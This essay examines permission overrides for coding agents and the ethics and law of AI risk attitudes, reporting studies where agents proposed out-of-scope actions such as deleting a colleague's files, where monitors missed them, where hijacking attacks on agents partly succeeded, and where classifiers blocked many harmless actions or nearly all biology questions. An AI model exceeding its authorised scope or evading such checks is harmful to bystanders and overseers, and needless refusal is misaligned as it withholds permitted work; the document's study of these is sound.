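Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked. OpenAI's 99.1% is the share of real requests that its reviewer approved, with no judgement of which requests were harmless. The remaining 0.9% includes justified denials, and the 99.1% may include dangerous actions. The approval rate therefore doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

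The tests for missed harm differ as well. OpenAI's Codex reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases, while the 17% miss rate for Anthropic's classifier comes from real sessions. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the artificial leaks in Anthropic's own test. The two overrides also review different actions, because the Codex reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as deleting old files or cancelling tasks on a shared system. They recorded which actions went beyond the intended scope and whether the product's own reviewer approved them. Then they added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and resubmitted the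 same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope approved, with scope stated | Authorised blocked, with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

These rates are far worse than the companies' own, mainly because the tasks were ambiguous. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so even a careful human reviewer might have approved them. But Anthropic says its classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the classifier had followed this principle consistently, it would have blocked many of the 13 actions it approved.

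The table doesn't rank the products either, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex's proposed 84.

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of mistake, which changing the threshold cannot do. Using a stronger model as the reviewer helped much less. Misses hardly changed for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from ten to one for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in the reasoning stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

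Yang and colleagues also show how Codex's risk rating can outweigh its authorisation rating. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised, meaning that the user probably hadn't agreed to them. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or small.

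Security tests are also hard to interpret because they measure the agent and the override together. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without either override, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the test is a weak measure of auto mode. Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, a safety company, auto mode's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

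### When a strict setting makes users less safe

An override protects only the people who leave it on. In 2026, before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission requests. About half of command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and many of them were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had approved every command beginning with "python".

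*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

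Anthropic's test results give a rough idea of how many users can switch off a strict setting before it catches fewer overeager actions than a lenient one. The fast filter alone catches 93.4% of overeager actions, and the full classifier catches 83%. Suppose everyone keeps the full classifier on, but the fast filter annoys a share x of users into switching off all protection. The fast filter then catches 93.4% × (1 − x) of overeager actions across all users, which is less than 83% once x exceeds 11%. The break-even share would be lower if the users who switch off protection run the longest and riskiest tasks.

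A quarter of sessions already skip permission requests, so 11% seems plausible. The comparison isn't exact, because those users were avoiding requests they had to answer themselves, whereas an agent can often work around a block without involving anyone. Still, the fast filter would block about 20 times as many harmless actions as the full classifier, so the agent would soon reach the limit of 20 blocks and the permission requests would return.

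Asking people more often can backfire even if they can't switch the requests off. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less careful with each request, and finds that a guard that refers more actions to them can let more harm through. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment on people, but it fits the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

Fewer requests don't necessarily make people more careful, though. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which only postpones the decision. They received 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that approved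 everything one by one. When the assistant asked about these actions, they approved two thirds of them.

The argument from fatigue is also limited as a defence of lenient settings, because it depends on users being free to switch the override off, and an employer can take away some of that freedom. A developer that profits from uninterrupted work has a reason to overestimate how many users would leave. The developer can also reduce interruptions without accepting more missed harms. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how programmers work with these agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start and keep checkpoints so users can undo mistakes. Results from Yang and colleagues support the first suggestion. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

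### Harm to people who have no setting

In one task from that test, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent proposes to delete some that belong to a colleague, and the reviewer approves. The colleague didn't write the rules or make the request, and may not find out until the files are gone. Customers whose records are in a company's database are in the same position. CORA, the override for phone agents, lets its user set a budget for harm, but neither coding agent gives the people its user might harm any comparable control.

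Anthropic's default rules give outsiders some protection. For example, they block the agent from changing shared resources it didn't create. But this is a soft rule, so the user can lift it by naming the resource. If a user tells the agent to cancel job 4127, and that job belongs to a colleague, the classifier may allow it because the request is explicit, in which case the user has accepted a risk on the colleague's behalf.

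Only the ban on leaking data stays in force by default after such a request. It protects customers and colleagues even from a user who is willing to take the risk, but it also blocks some harmless transfers. Extending that protection to other people's files or jobs would be harder, because the classifier often can't determine who owns them. Yang and colleagues found that when the scope was stated, reviewing models approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without the results of earlier commands and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds these results to reduce the risk of the classifier being hijacked, and so accepts a greater risk to the owners of those jobs.

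## Whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should have: two philosophical proposals

The user of a coding agent can accept a risk on behalf of a colleague who cannot change its settings. Philosophers have asked more generally whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should apply. Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), argues that the answer changes what the agent should do, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities and on how bad each outcome would be. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask how developers should build agents for users with different attitudes to risk. The research organisation Rethink Priorities produced their report with funding from OpenAI.

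### The moral proxy problem

Thoma considers agents such as driverless cars, trading programs and nursing robots, which act without continuous human input but can't bear moral responsibility. She treats each as a moral proxy, meaning that it makes decisions on behalf of some human. The moral proxy problem is to determine which human. It could be a "low-level agent", such as a car's owner or the driver the car replaces, or a "high-level agent", such as a developer or regulator, who controls the behaviour of many cars at once.

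Sometimes both would make the same choices, and the distinction wouldn't matter. Drivers might all welcome a common driving style that prevents traffic jams, for example. But Thoma argues that the two can reasonably disagree about risk. In her main example, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody.

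Going to the second accident saves more lives in expectation, 1.5 against 1, so an AI agent designed in the standard way, to maximise the expectation of the goal its designer specified, would go there. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Her case is stronger if the chance of saving the three is only 34%, because the standard approach still requires the gamble, for an expected 1.02 lives.

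People are often cautious about money because an extra $100 matters less to someone who already has plenty. Caution about saving lives can't be explained this way, because the third life saved is worth as much as the first. Thoma calls this caution "pure" risk aversion. She argues that if the rescue centre stands in for an individual human coordinator, its design should allow for it.

### One bet or a hundred

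The economist Paul Samuelson discussed a similar pattern in 1963. Suppose a coin toss wins $200 or loses $100. Many people would refuse a single toss but accept a series of 100. A single toss has a 50% chance of losing money. The series has an average gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of losing money overall, which happens if 33 or fewer tosses win.

The rescue choice has the same structure. Compared with the certain rescue, the gamble saves two more people or one fewer, with equal probability. Suppose a developer must decide 100 such choices at once. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution that seemed reasonable in one coordinator would therefore save about 50 fewer people, on average, across the fleet.

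Thoma's other example is a driverless car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 such choices, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Changing lanes has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250 people.

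Thoma concludes that an agent acting for an individual may need to be risk-averse, while one acting for a developer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each choice. This follows even if the regulator is not risk-neutral about the total. For a single coin toss, the CVaR (here, the average of the worst 5% of cases) is a loss of $100, so a cautious chooser refuses. For the total from 100 tosses, it is a gain of about $1,900. The same risk measure and tail level can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the designer applies them to one action or to the whole fleet.

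Thoma finds a serious drawback in each answer to the moral proxy problem. If agents copy the caution of individuals, regulators would have to accept a total outcome that is almost certainly worse. If agents follow the high-level view, governments and companies gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. Users may also have to accept choices they would never have made, such as saving nobody when the agent could have saved someone for certain.

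She sees some promise in the principle that the state shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree, which favours letting individuals choose. But a developer who follows it has to ignore the known effects of a decision that covers the whole fleet. She doesn't claim to have a general solution.

Individuals can face repeated choices too. A programmer whose agent runs thousands of commands, each with a small and reversible downside, is in much the same position as someone offered 100 coin tosses, and has little reason to be cautious about each one. Thoma acknowledges that the two perspectives differ mainly when a choice is rare and has high stakes for the individual.

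### When the outcomes are linked

Thoma's calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. This is doubtful for a fleet of agents that run on the same model, because they may share a fault. The table keeps the chance of success in each risky rescue at 50% but varies how the 100 outcomes depend on one another.

| Relationship between outcomes | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Average saved in the worst 5% of cases |
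|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 150 | 0.04% | About 119 |
| 1% chance of a shared fault that makes every rescue fail | 150 | About 1% | About 95 |
| 10% chance of such a fault | 150 | About 10% | 0 |
| All succeed or all fail | 150 | 50% | 0 |

Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people in every row. A regulator who judges by the worst 5% of cases would therefore prefer to gamble if the outcomes are independent, but a 1% chance of a shared fault would change that decision. More repetitions would not help, because the chance of a disaster cannot fall below the chance of the fault.

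Errors in the probability estimates have a similar effect. If the real chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, changing lanes kills 400 people on average, while staying kills 300. Every car that uses the same estimate makes the same mistake, so the errors don't cancel out. Thoma deliberately limits her argument to agents that can assign precise probabilities.

Her argument for risk neutrality is therefore convincing for small, unrelated harms, but not for harms with a common cause. In that case a developer or regulator may have more reason to be cautious than any user, because a fault that destroys a few of each user's files could destroy millions across the fleet.

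### Risk-weighted expected utility

Thoma needs a theory on which pure risk aversion is rational, and she cites the philosopher Lara Buchak. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that people can agree on the probability and value of every outcome and still reasonably disagree about what to do. They may differ in how they trade off making the worst outcomes less bad against making the best outcomes better.

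Her rule ranks the outcomes from worst to best. Their utilities, u₁ to uₙ, measure how much the chooser values them, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one ranked i. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The worst outcome counts in full because the chooser is certain to get at least that much. Each improvement on it gets the weight r(p), where r is the risk function and p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expectation. A cautious person gives improvements less weight than their probability, for example by using r(p) = p².

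For Samuelson's bet, with dollars as utility, the worst outcome is −100 and the possible improvement is 300:

- risk-neutral: −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, so accept;
- cautious: −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25, so refuse.

Squaring the probability means valuing a bet at the average of the worse of two independent attempts. Both tosses win only a quarter of the time, so the worse result averages −$25. The same rule values the total from 100 tosses at about $4,150. The rule therefore matches the people who refuse one toss but accept a hundred.

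CVaR is a special case of this rule. To reproduce it at a tail level of α, the chooser uses:

r(p) = 0 if p is at most 1 − α, and otherwise r(p) = (p − 1 + α) / α

At a tail level of 5%, an improvement whose probability is 95% or less gets no weight. The REU is then the average utility in the worst 5% of cases. If utility is the negative of harm, this is the CVaR with its sign reversed. The CVaR function meets Buchak's requirements that r(0) is 0, r(1) is 1, and r never falls as p rises.

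She also suggests that r should perhaps always rise, so that a better chance of a benefit is always worth something. CVaR fails this stricter condition. At a tail level of 5%, a bet with a 90% chance of winning $200 and a 10% chance of losing $100 has the same CVaR as a bet with those probabilities reversed. A designer can avoid this by mixing CVaR with the expected value.

Applying these rules to Thoma's two examples shows that they are less alike than they seem.

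| Rule | Rescue | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Gamble on saving three | Change lanes |
| REU with r(p) = p² | Save one for certain | Change lanes |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | Save one for certain | Change lanes |
| Worst case | Save one for certain | Stay in lane |

Moderate caution explains choosing the certain rescue but not staying in the lane. CVaR favours staying only at a tail level below 0.2%, and a risk function that raises p to a power favours it only if the power is above about 480. Caution that strong is close to the attitude of someone who never drives because of the risk of an accident, which Buchak calls unreasonable. People who would stay in the lane may have a different reason, such as thinking it worse to steer towards danger than to carry on. A setting for risk attitude wouldn't capture that reason.

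Some cautious rules also refuse the series of 100 tosses. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how developers can train a language model to be cautious with money and other resources by writing that attitude into a description of its character. The answer key for one of the paper's test questions uses the utility function −e^(−αx), with α at 0.01. If x is in dollars, one toss is as bad as a certain loss of about $36. The values of independent bets add up under this rule, so 100 tosses are as bad as a certain loss of about $3,550, even though they have only a 0.04% chance of losing money.

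The entropic measure in Chen's insurance contract for agents is the same rule in another form. If the harms are independent, it can cause the waste that Thoma warns about.

### Copying the user or constraining the tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two ways to design an agent. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, as a good personal assistant might. An "off-the-shelf tool" is a means to a good result, and the developer sets or limits its attitude to risk.

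The choice between tools and proxies depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious client learns that a financial adviser secretly gambled their pension and won, leaving them slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If caution is only a way to end up with enough money, the client has lost nothing, a view that favours tools. If people also care about which risks others take on their behalf, the adviser harmed the client despite the profit, and this view favours proxies.

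Many designs lie between the two proposals. An agent could copy its user's attitude except where that attitude is reckless, or start from a default that the user can partly adjust. A developer could also offer several agents with different fixed attitudes, or one whose caution depends on the subject. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some models already have a stable attitude to risk, so a developer who doesn't choose one is unlikely to get a neutral agent.

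Clatterbuck and colleagues think the case for tools is stronger overall. They take the menu of funds in an American workplace pension as their model. In one broker's example, the menu has three portfolios, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Growth of $10,000 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $892,028 | 44.4% |

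Experts limit the range, and savers choose within it after seeing how each option would have performed. An AI travel agent could work the same way, with published figures on how often its cautious and bold versions miss flights and how long their users wait at airports. Such figures are harder to produce for proxies, because each one behaves differently.

The pension menu works partly because savers bear their own losses. If a company chose a bold agent to manage its customers' records, the published results would help the company, but the customers would have no choice of agent.

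### Who is responsible for the agent's choice

Clatterbuck and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Sven Nyholm to answer the concern that nobody may be responsible for harm done by an agent that acts by itself. In it, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and supervises it, and so bears most or all of the responsibility.

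They distinguish four levels of responsibility: causing an outcome, intending it, being able to give reasons for it, and understanding why those reasons are morally good or bad. They don't expect AI agents to reach the last level soon, so the people who design, direct and supervise the agent must answer for it. The developer's design affects how responsibility is divided. A user who has a real chance to supervise may bear much of it. If the company monitors the agent and the user can't intervene, the company bears more.

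Asking the user to approve an action does not by itself make the user responsible for it. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a last-second approval counts as real agreement only if the user has enough time and information. In their view, Uber's arrangements before the Tempe crash exposed its operator to legal liability without giving her enough support to bear the moral responsibility. Approval fatigue among users of coding agents raises the same concern.

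Thoma doubts that responsibility is so easy to share. It seems unfair to blame the developer for the total deaths if a fleet copies its users' caution and more people die as a result, or to blame an owner if the fleet is risk-neutral and their car makes a choice they would have rejected. A menu partly solves this, because the developer can be responsible for the range of options and the default, and the user for choosing among them. But a menu doesn't give anyone the authority to accept risks for other people.

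### Finding out how much risk a user accepts

A proxy needs to know its user's attitude to risk, and asking about imaginary bets is a poor way to learn it. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a 2002 experiment in which the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people a series of choices between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. People were more cautious when the money was real than when it was imaginary, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only when it was real. An agent that learns its user's attitude from a set-up questionnaire may therefore take bigger risks than the user would, particularly in the most important decisions.

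Different ways of asking people about risk can give opposite answers about which of two people is more cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, such general self-reports predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. The agent could then start from a broad category and adjust it for each subject area, since the same person may be bold about flights and cautious about a pension. In their illustration, someone who answers 0 or 1 arrives at the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 arrives one hour before.

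A more recent paper, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), compared written instructions with past choices. In its experiment, 267 American adults made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 similar choices. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, was given a participant's first set of choices and predicted 74% of the second set. Another was given only the written instructions and predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

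The gap is small, but when participants had to pick an agent to act for them, they chose the one that represented them more accurately about as often as they would have by guessing. A settings page that lets users describe their attitude to risk in words may therefore give them less control than they think.

This result is compatible with preferring simple self-reports, because Ellis and Huang used choices with real payments to predict very similar choices, while the German survey used a general question to predict many kinds of behaviour. Neither study measured how cautious people want an AI agent to be, and how someone gambles with a bonus payment is weak evidence of the risks they would want an agent to take with other people's data.

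### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

A developer has to choose a default before learning anything about the user. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Once they know the person's attitude, they should use it.

Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back of a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. This holds even if everyone turns out to have preferred travelling without working belts.

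Buchak's rule is much less cautious than the worst-case measure, because the attitude to risk must be reasonable. In one of her examples, a successful music career is worth ten times as much to someone as a successful legal career. Choosing law would be too cautious if the chance of succeeding in music were 98%, and choosing music would be too bold if it were 0.1%. Between these extremes, many attitudes are reasonable, and she says it may be impossible to draw a precise line. A developer therefore can't apply the rule until someone decides which attitudes count as reasonable, and a developer who decides this alone still has a lot of control over the default.

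Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client reduces the client's chance of a large return, and future income matters as much as past savings. Treating the loss as more important assumes the risk aversion that the rule is supposed to justify. They don't recommend a cautious default in every case. The developer has to compare the two harms, and they think the result will depend on the developer's own attitude to risk.

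One reply is that too much caution is often easier to correct than too little. A user who finds an agent too cautious can change the setting and has usually lost only some time, but may learn that an agent is too bold only after it has deleted files. This supports a cautious default for rare, irreversible actions. The reply is much weaker for a pension, because decades of lost growth are also hard to recover, and for any setting that the user can't find or change.

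### People who never agreed

The driver with the broken seat belts can ask the passengers, but a driverless car can't ask every pedestrian. If everyone the car might hit had a veto, the most cautious person would decide for all of them and would probably keep every driverless car off the road.

A veto couldn't work in Thoma's lane example, because the person at the roadside would veto staying in the lane and the people in the other car would veto changing lanes. The car can't avoid the decision, since carrying on is one of the two dangerous options. A nursing robot has a similar problem. If it doesn't call a nurse, its patient may die, but if it calls one needlessly, another patient may have to wait, so whoever is most cautious on behalf of one patient may be reckless on behalf of the other.

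People might instead agree to a policy before they know how it will affect them. Suppose each of the four people in the rescue example has a 25% chance of being the one at the first accident and a 75% chance of being among the three at the second. The certain rescue then gives each person a 25% chance of survival, and the gamble gives each a 37.5% chance. Each will either live or die, and the gamble makes living more likely, so all four should prefer it however cautious they are. Buchak's rule gives the same answer if the chooser applies it to each person separately. Only someone who is cautious about the total number saved would find the certain rescue attractive.

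Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, makes a related objection to Buchak's wider theory of fair distribution, which gives extra weight to the worst off. Nebel argues that the theory leads to some choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people. For an AI override, this is a reason to consider the risk to each affected person as well as the total harm. A regulator who is cautious only about the total may choose a policy that leaves everyone affected worse protected.

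But people are rarely equally likely to be in every position. Someone who walks everywhere is more likely to be the pedestrian than the passenger, and has good reason to reject a policy that makes passengers safer at pedestrians' expense. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a condition from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that takes this into account: exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person.

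This condition is stricter than counting total harm, though it doesn't require asking everyone. A pedestrian exposed to driverless cars might get safer roads in return, but a colleague whose files are put at risk to save someone else time may get nothing. The condition also covers people who are affected without being directly harmed. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare them to cautious drivers in Chicago, who sometimes have to exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. If many bold agents enter a market, cautious people may have to take more risks to compete.

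### Which risks developers put first

Developers could protect third parties voluntarily, but interviews suggest that they usually put commercial risks first. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who worked on different agent products. The researchers randomly picked five risks that each developer had called relevant, and the developer ranked them and explained the order.

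| Consideration in ranking the risks | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 |
| Whether users would adopt the product | 13 |
| Severity of failures in service | 12 |
| Compliance with regulation | 11 |
| Clients' concerns and business priorities | 9 |

These numbers show how many developers mentioned each consideration, not how much weight they gave it. Addressing some of these considerations also protects outsiders. For example, an agent that leaks customers' data harms those customers as well as the company's reputation. But developers gave less priority to wider harms, such as job losses, that were less tied to the product's success.

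They also had practical reasons to put off safety work. Twenty-two of the 35 said it increased engineering costs, 12 said it could make the agent perform worse, and 9 said they lacked time. Fifteen described risks that they saw as partly another team's responsibility or outside their own role. One said that if the agent's results were not reproducible despite their efforts, it was "basically the organization's responsibility".

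All the developers worked at one company, and the researchers recruited only people who had dealt with the risks of agents, so the numbers may not apply to the whole industry. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews were also IBM employees at the time, although they developed the themes with colleagues from outside the company. The study doesn't measure how risk-averse the developers were. Someone can be very cautious about losing a client and hardly think about a stranger whose data the agent might expose.

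This weakens the case for letting the developer's attitude settle the default, which Clatterbuck and colleagues partly allow. A developer's caution protects third parties only if harm to them also hurts the business. Regulation can create that connection, and the fact that 11 developers considered compliance suggests that it sometimes does. They named the EU's data protection law and its AI Act among the things that drove them to act.

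## The EU AI Act: who judges that the remaining risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act, one of the laws that the IBM developers mentioned, requires the developers of some AI systems to reduce risk to an acceptable level. It doesn't specify a risk measure or a level, so somebody else has to choose both.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and those that keep a water or gas supply safe. The override itself can make a system high-risk. Amendments from July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), count a part of an AI system as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Most other applications, including customer service chatbots, face few rules or none, according to *Risk levels*, a guide by the German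 regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A coding agent that deletes a colleague's files would usually belong to this group. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules, and the most advanced general-purpose models have duties of their own.

### One definition, several risk measures

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, defines risk as "the combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. *Risk*, a glossary entry by the EU's railway agency (ERA), quotes almost the same definition from a 2023 regulation on product safety, so the gap is not specific to AI.

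Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply, and its override can shut off the water if it suspects contamination. The developer can choose from three designs. The last three columns give the number of people harmed in a year.

| Design | Consequences | Expectation | CVaR of the worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off at any anomaly | Dry taps harm 40 people every year | 40 | 40 | 40 |
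| Wait for a laboratory test | 1% chance that contaminated water harms 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Rely on automatic sensors | Dry taps harm 25 every year; 0.01% chance that a shared sensor fault harms 5,000 more | 25.5 | 35 | 5,025 |

A developer would choose the laboratory test when using the expectation, the sensors when using CVaR, and the immediate shut-off when using the worst case. The developer could defend any of these choices under the Act.

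The expectation and CVaR both combine probability with severity, as the definition requires. A developer who prefers CVaR could cite the EU's precautionary principle, which favours caution when the risks of a new technology are uncertain.

Judging a design by its worst case is harder to reconcile with a definition of risk that includes probability. But the European Commission's *Article 9* limits the duty to identify risks to those that are known or "reasonably foreseeable", and requires developers to eliminate or reduce them "in as far as technically feasible", without mentioning cost. A developer could therefore set aside risks that are neither known nor reasonably foreseeable and judge the design by the worst outcome that remains, much as Mobileye does by assuming limits on other drivers' behaviour.

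Even VaR would fit Article 9, which requires developers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A limit of 1% on the chance of harming more than 100 people would be one such threshold. The laboratory design would pass that test however many people the contamination harmed. The same flaw helped persuade bank regulators to replace VaR.

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so a developer can't approve 20 hazards one at a time and ignore their combined risk.

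Adding up the total risk is difficult because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A system might reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, and there is no accepted way to convert those rejections into an equivalent number of injuries. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology project description *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* calls this a puzzle because "risk" implies a quantity, but harm to fundamental rights requires a qualitative judgement.

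### Who does the judging

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the sentence doesn't identify the judge. Four groups share the job.

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, judges the risk first. It lists the hazards, picks the metrics and thresholds, and tests the system before selling it. In most cases it also certifies its own compliance. Because the developer must set the thresholds in advance, it can't change them after a bad result, but it can still choose lenient ones at the start.

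Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, can narrow the developer's choice. If the Commission accepts one of their standards, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers. If a standard required developers to compare average harm with a limit, the expectation would in practice become the usual risk measure across the EU without any legislator having voted for it.

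The deployer decides how staff supervise the system, within the options the developer has identified. A town that bought the water system might keep an engineer on duty all night or rely only on an alarm that wakes one.

National authorities enforce the rules for most high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendments give the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on risk and human oversight. It could use these guidelines to recommend a risk measure.

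These duties are not yet in force. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without anyone judging its remaining risk under Article 9.

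### The power to stop a system

Article 14 of the Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that supervisors can disregard or reverse their output and stop them with a button or a similar procedure. Because stopping can itself be dangerous, the system must come to a halt "in a safe state".

The article does not require an automatic override. It makes human oversight depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context, but provides no scale for any of them. Developers must help supervisors stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. This awareness may not help much, given that Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

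In one case, the Act sets the number of human checkers. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each checker confirms 10% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, the pair confirms 1% of false matches but rejects 19% of true ones. The legislators accepted more missed identifications in exchange for fewer false ones, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate.

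### General-purpose models: criteria set by the developer

Models such as Claude and GPT come under a different part of the Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how to do this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI expressed support for the Code, but Meta refused to sign it.

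The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that deals with acceptable risk. A developer who signs the Code must:

1. estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk;
2. define measurable tiers of risk, based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that it has not reached;
3. explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable;
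4. apply them with a safety margin;
5. release the model only if every systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

The estimate in the first step can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate", but a word is not enough to calculate an expectation or a CVaR. The tiers don't have to include probability. If a tier is "can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen", a model reaches it whether one user in a thousand or one in a billion would try. In that respect the tier works like a worst-case measure.

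The developer also chooses the safety margin. Suppose a tier starts at a score of 60% on a test of dangerous biology, and a model scores 48%. Past tests have underestimated what models can do by up to 8 points, and better tools may add another 5 after release. A margin of 8 points gives 56%, which keeps the model below the tier, but a margin of 13 gives 61%, so the developer has to treat the model as having reached it. The Code mentions both kinds of uncertainty and the possibility that users will get round the safeguards, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

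The Code suggests safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, like those on Fable 5. It also encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but it sets no limit on over-refusal. A developer could block nearly all biology questions, as Anthropic did at first, and still satisfy the Code.

Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a detailed justification, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The public may see much less, since developers need to publish summaries only under limited conditions, according to CSET, such as when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market.

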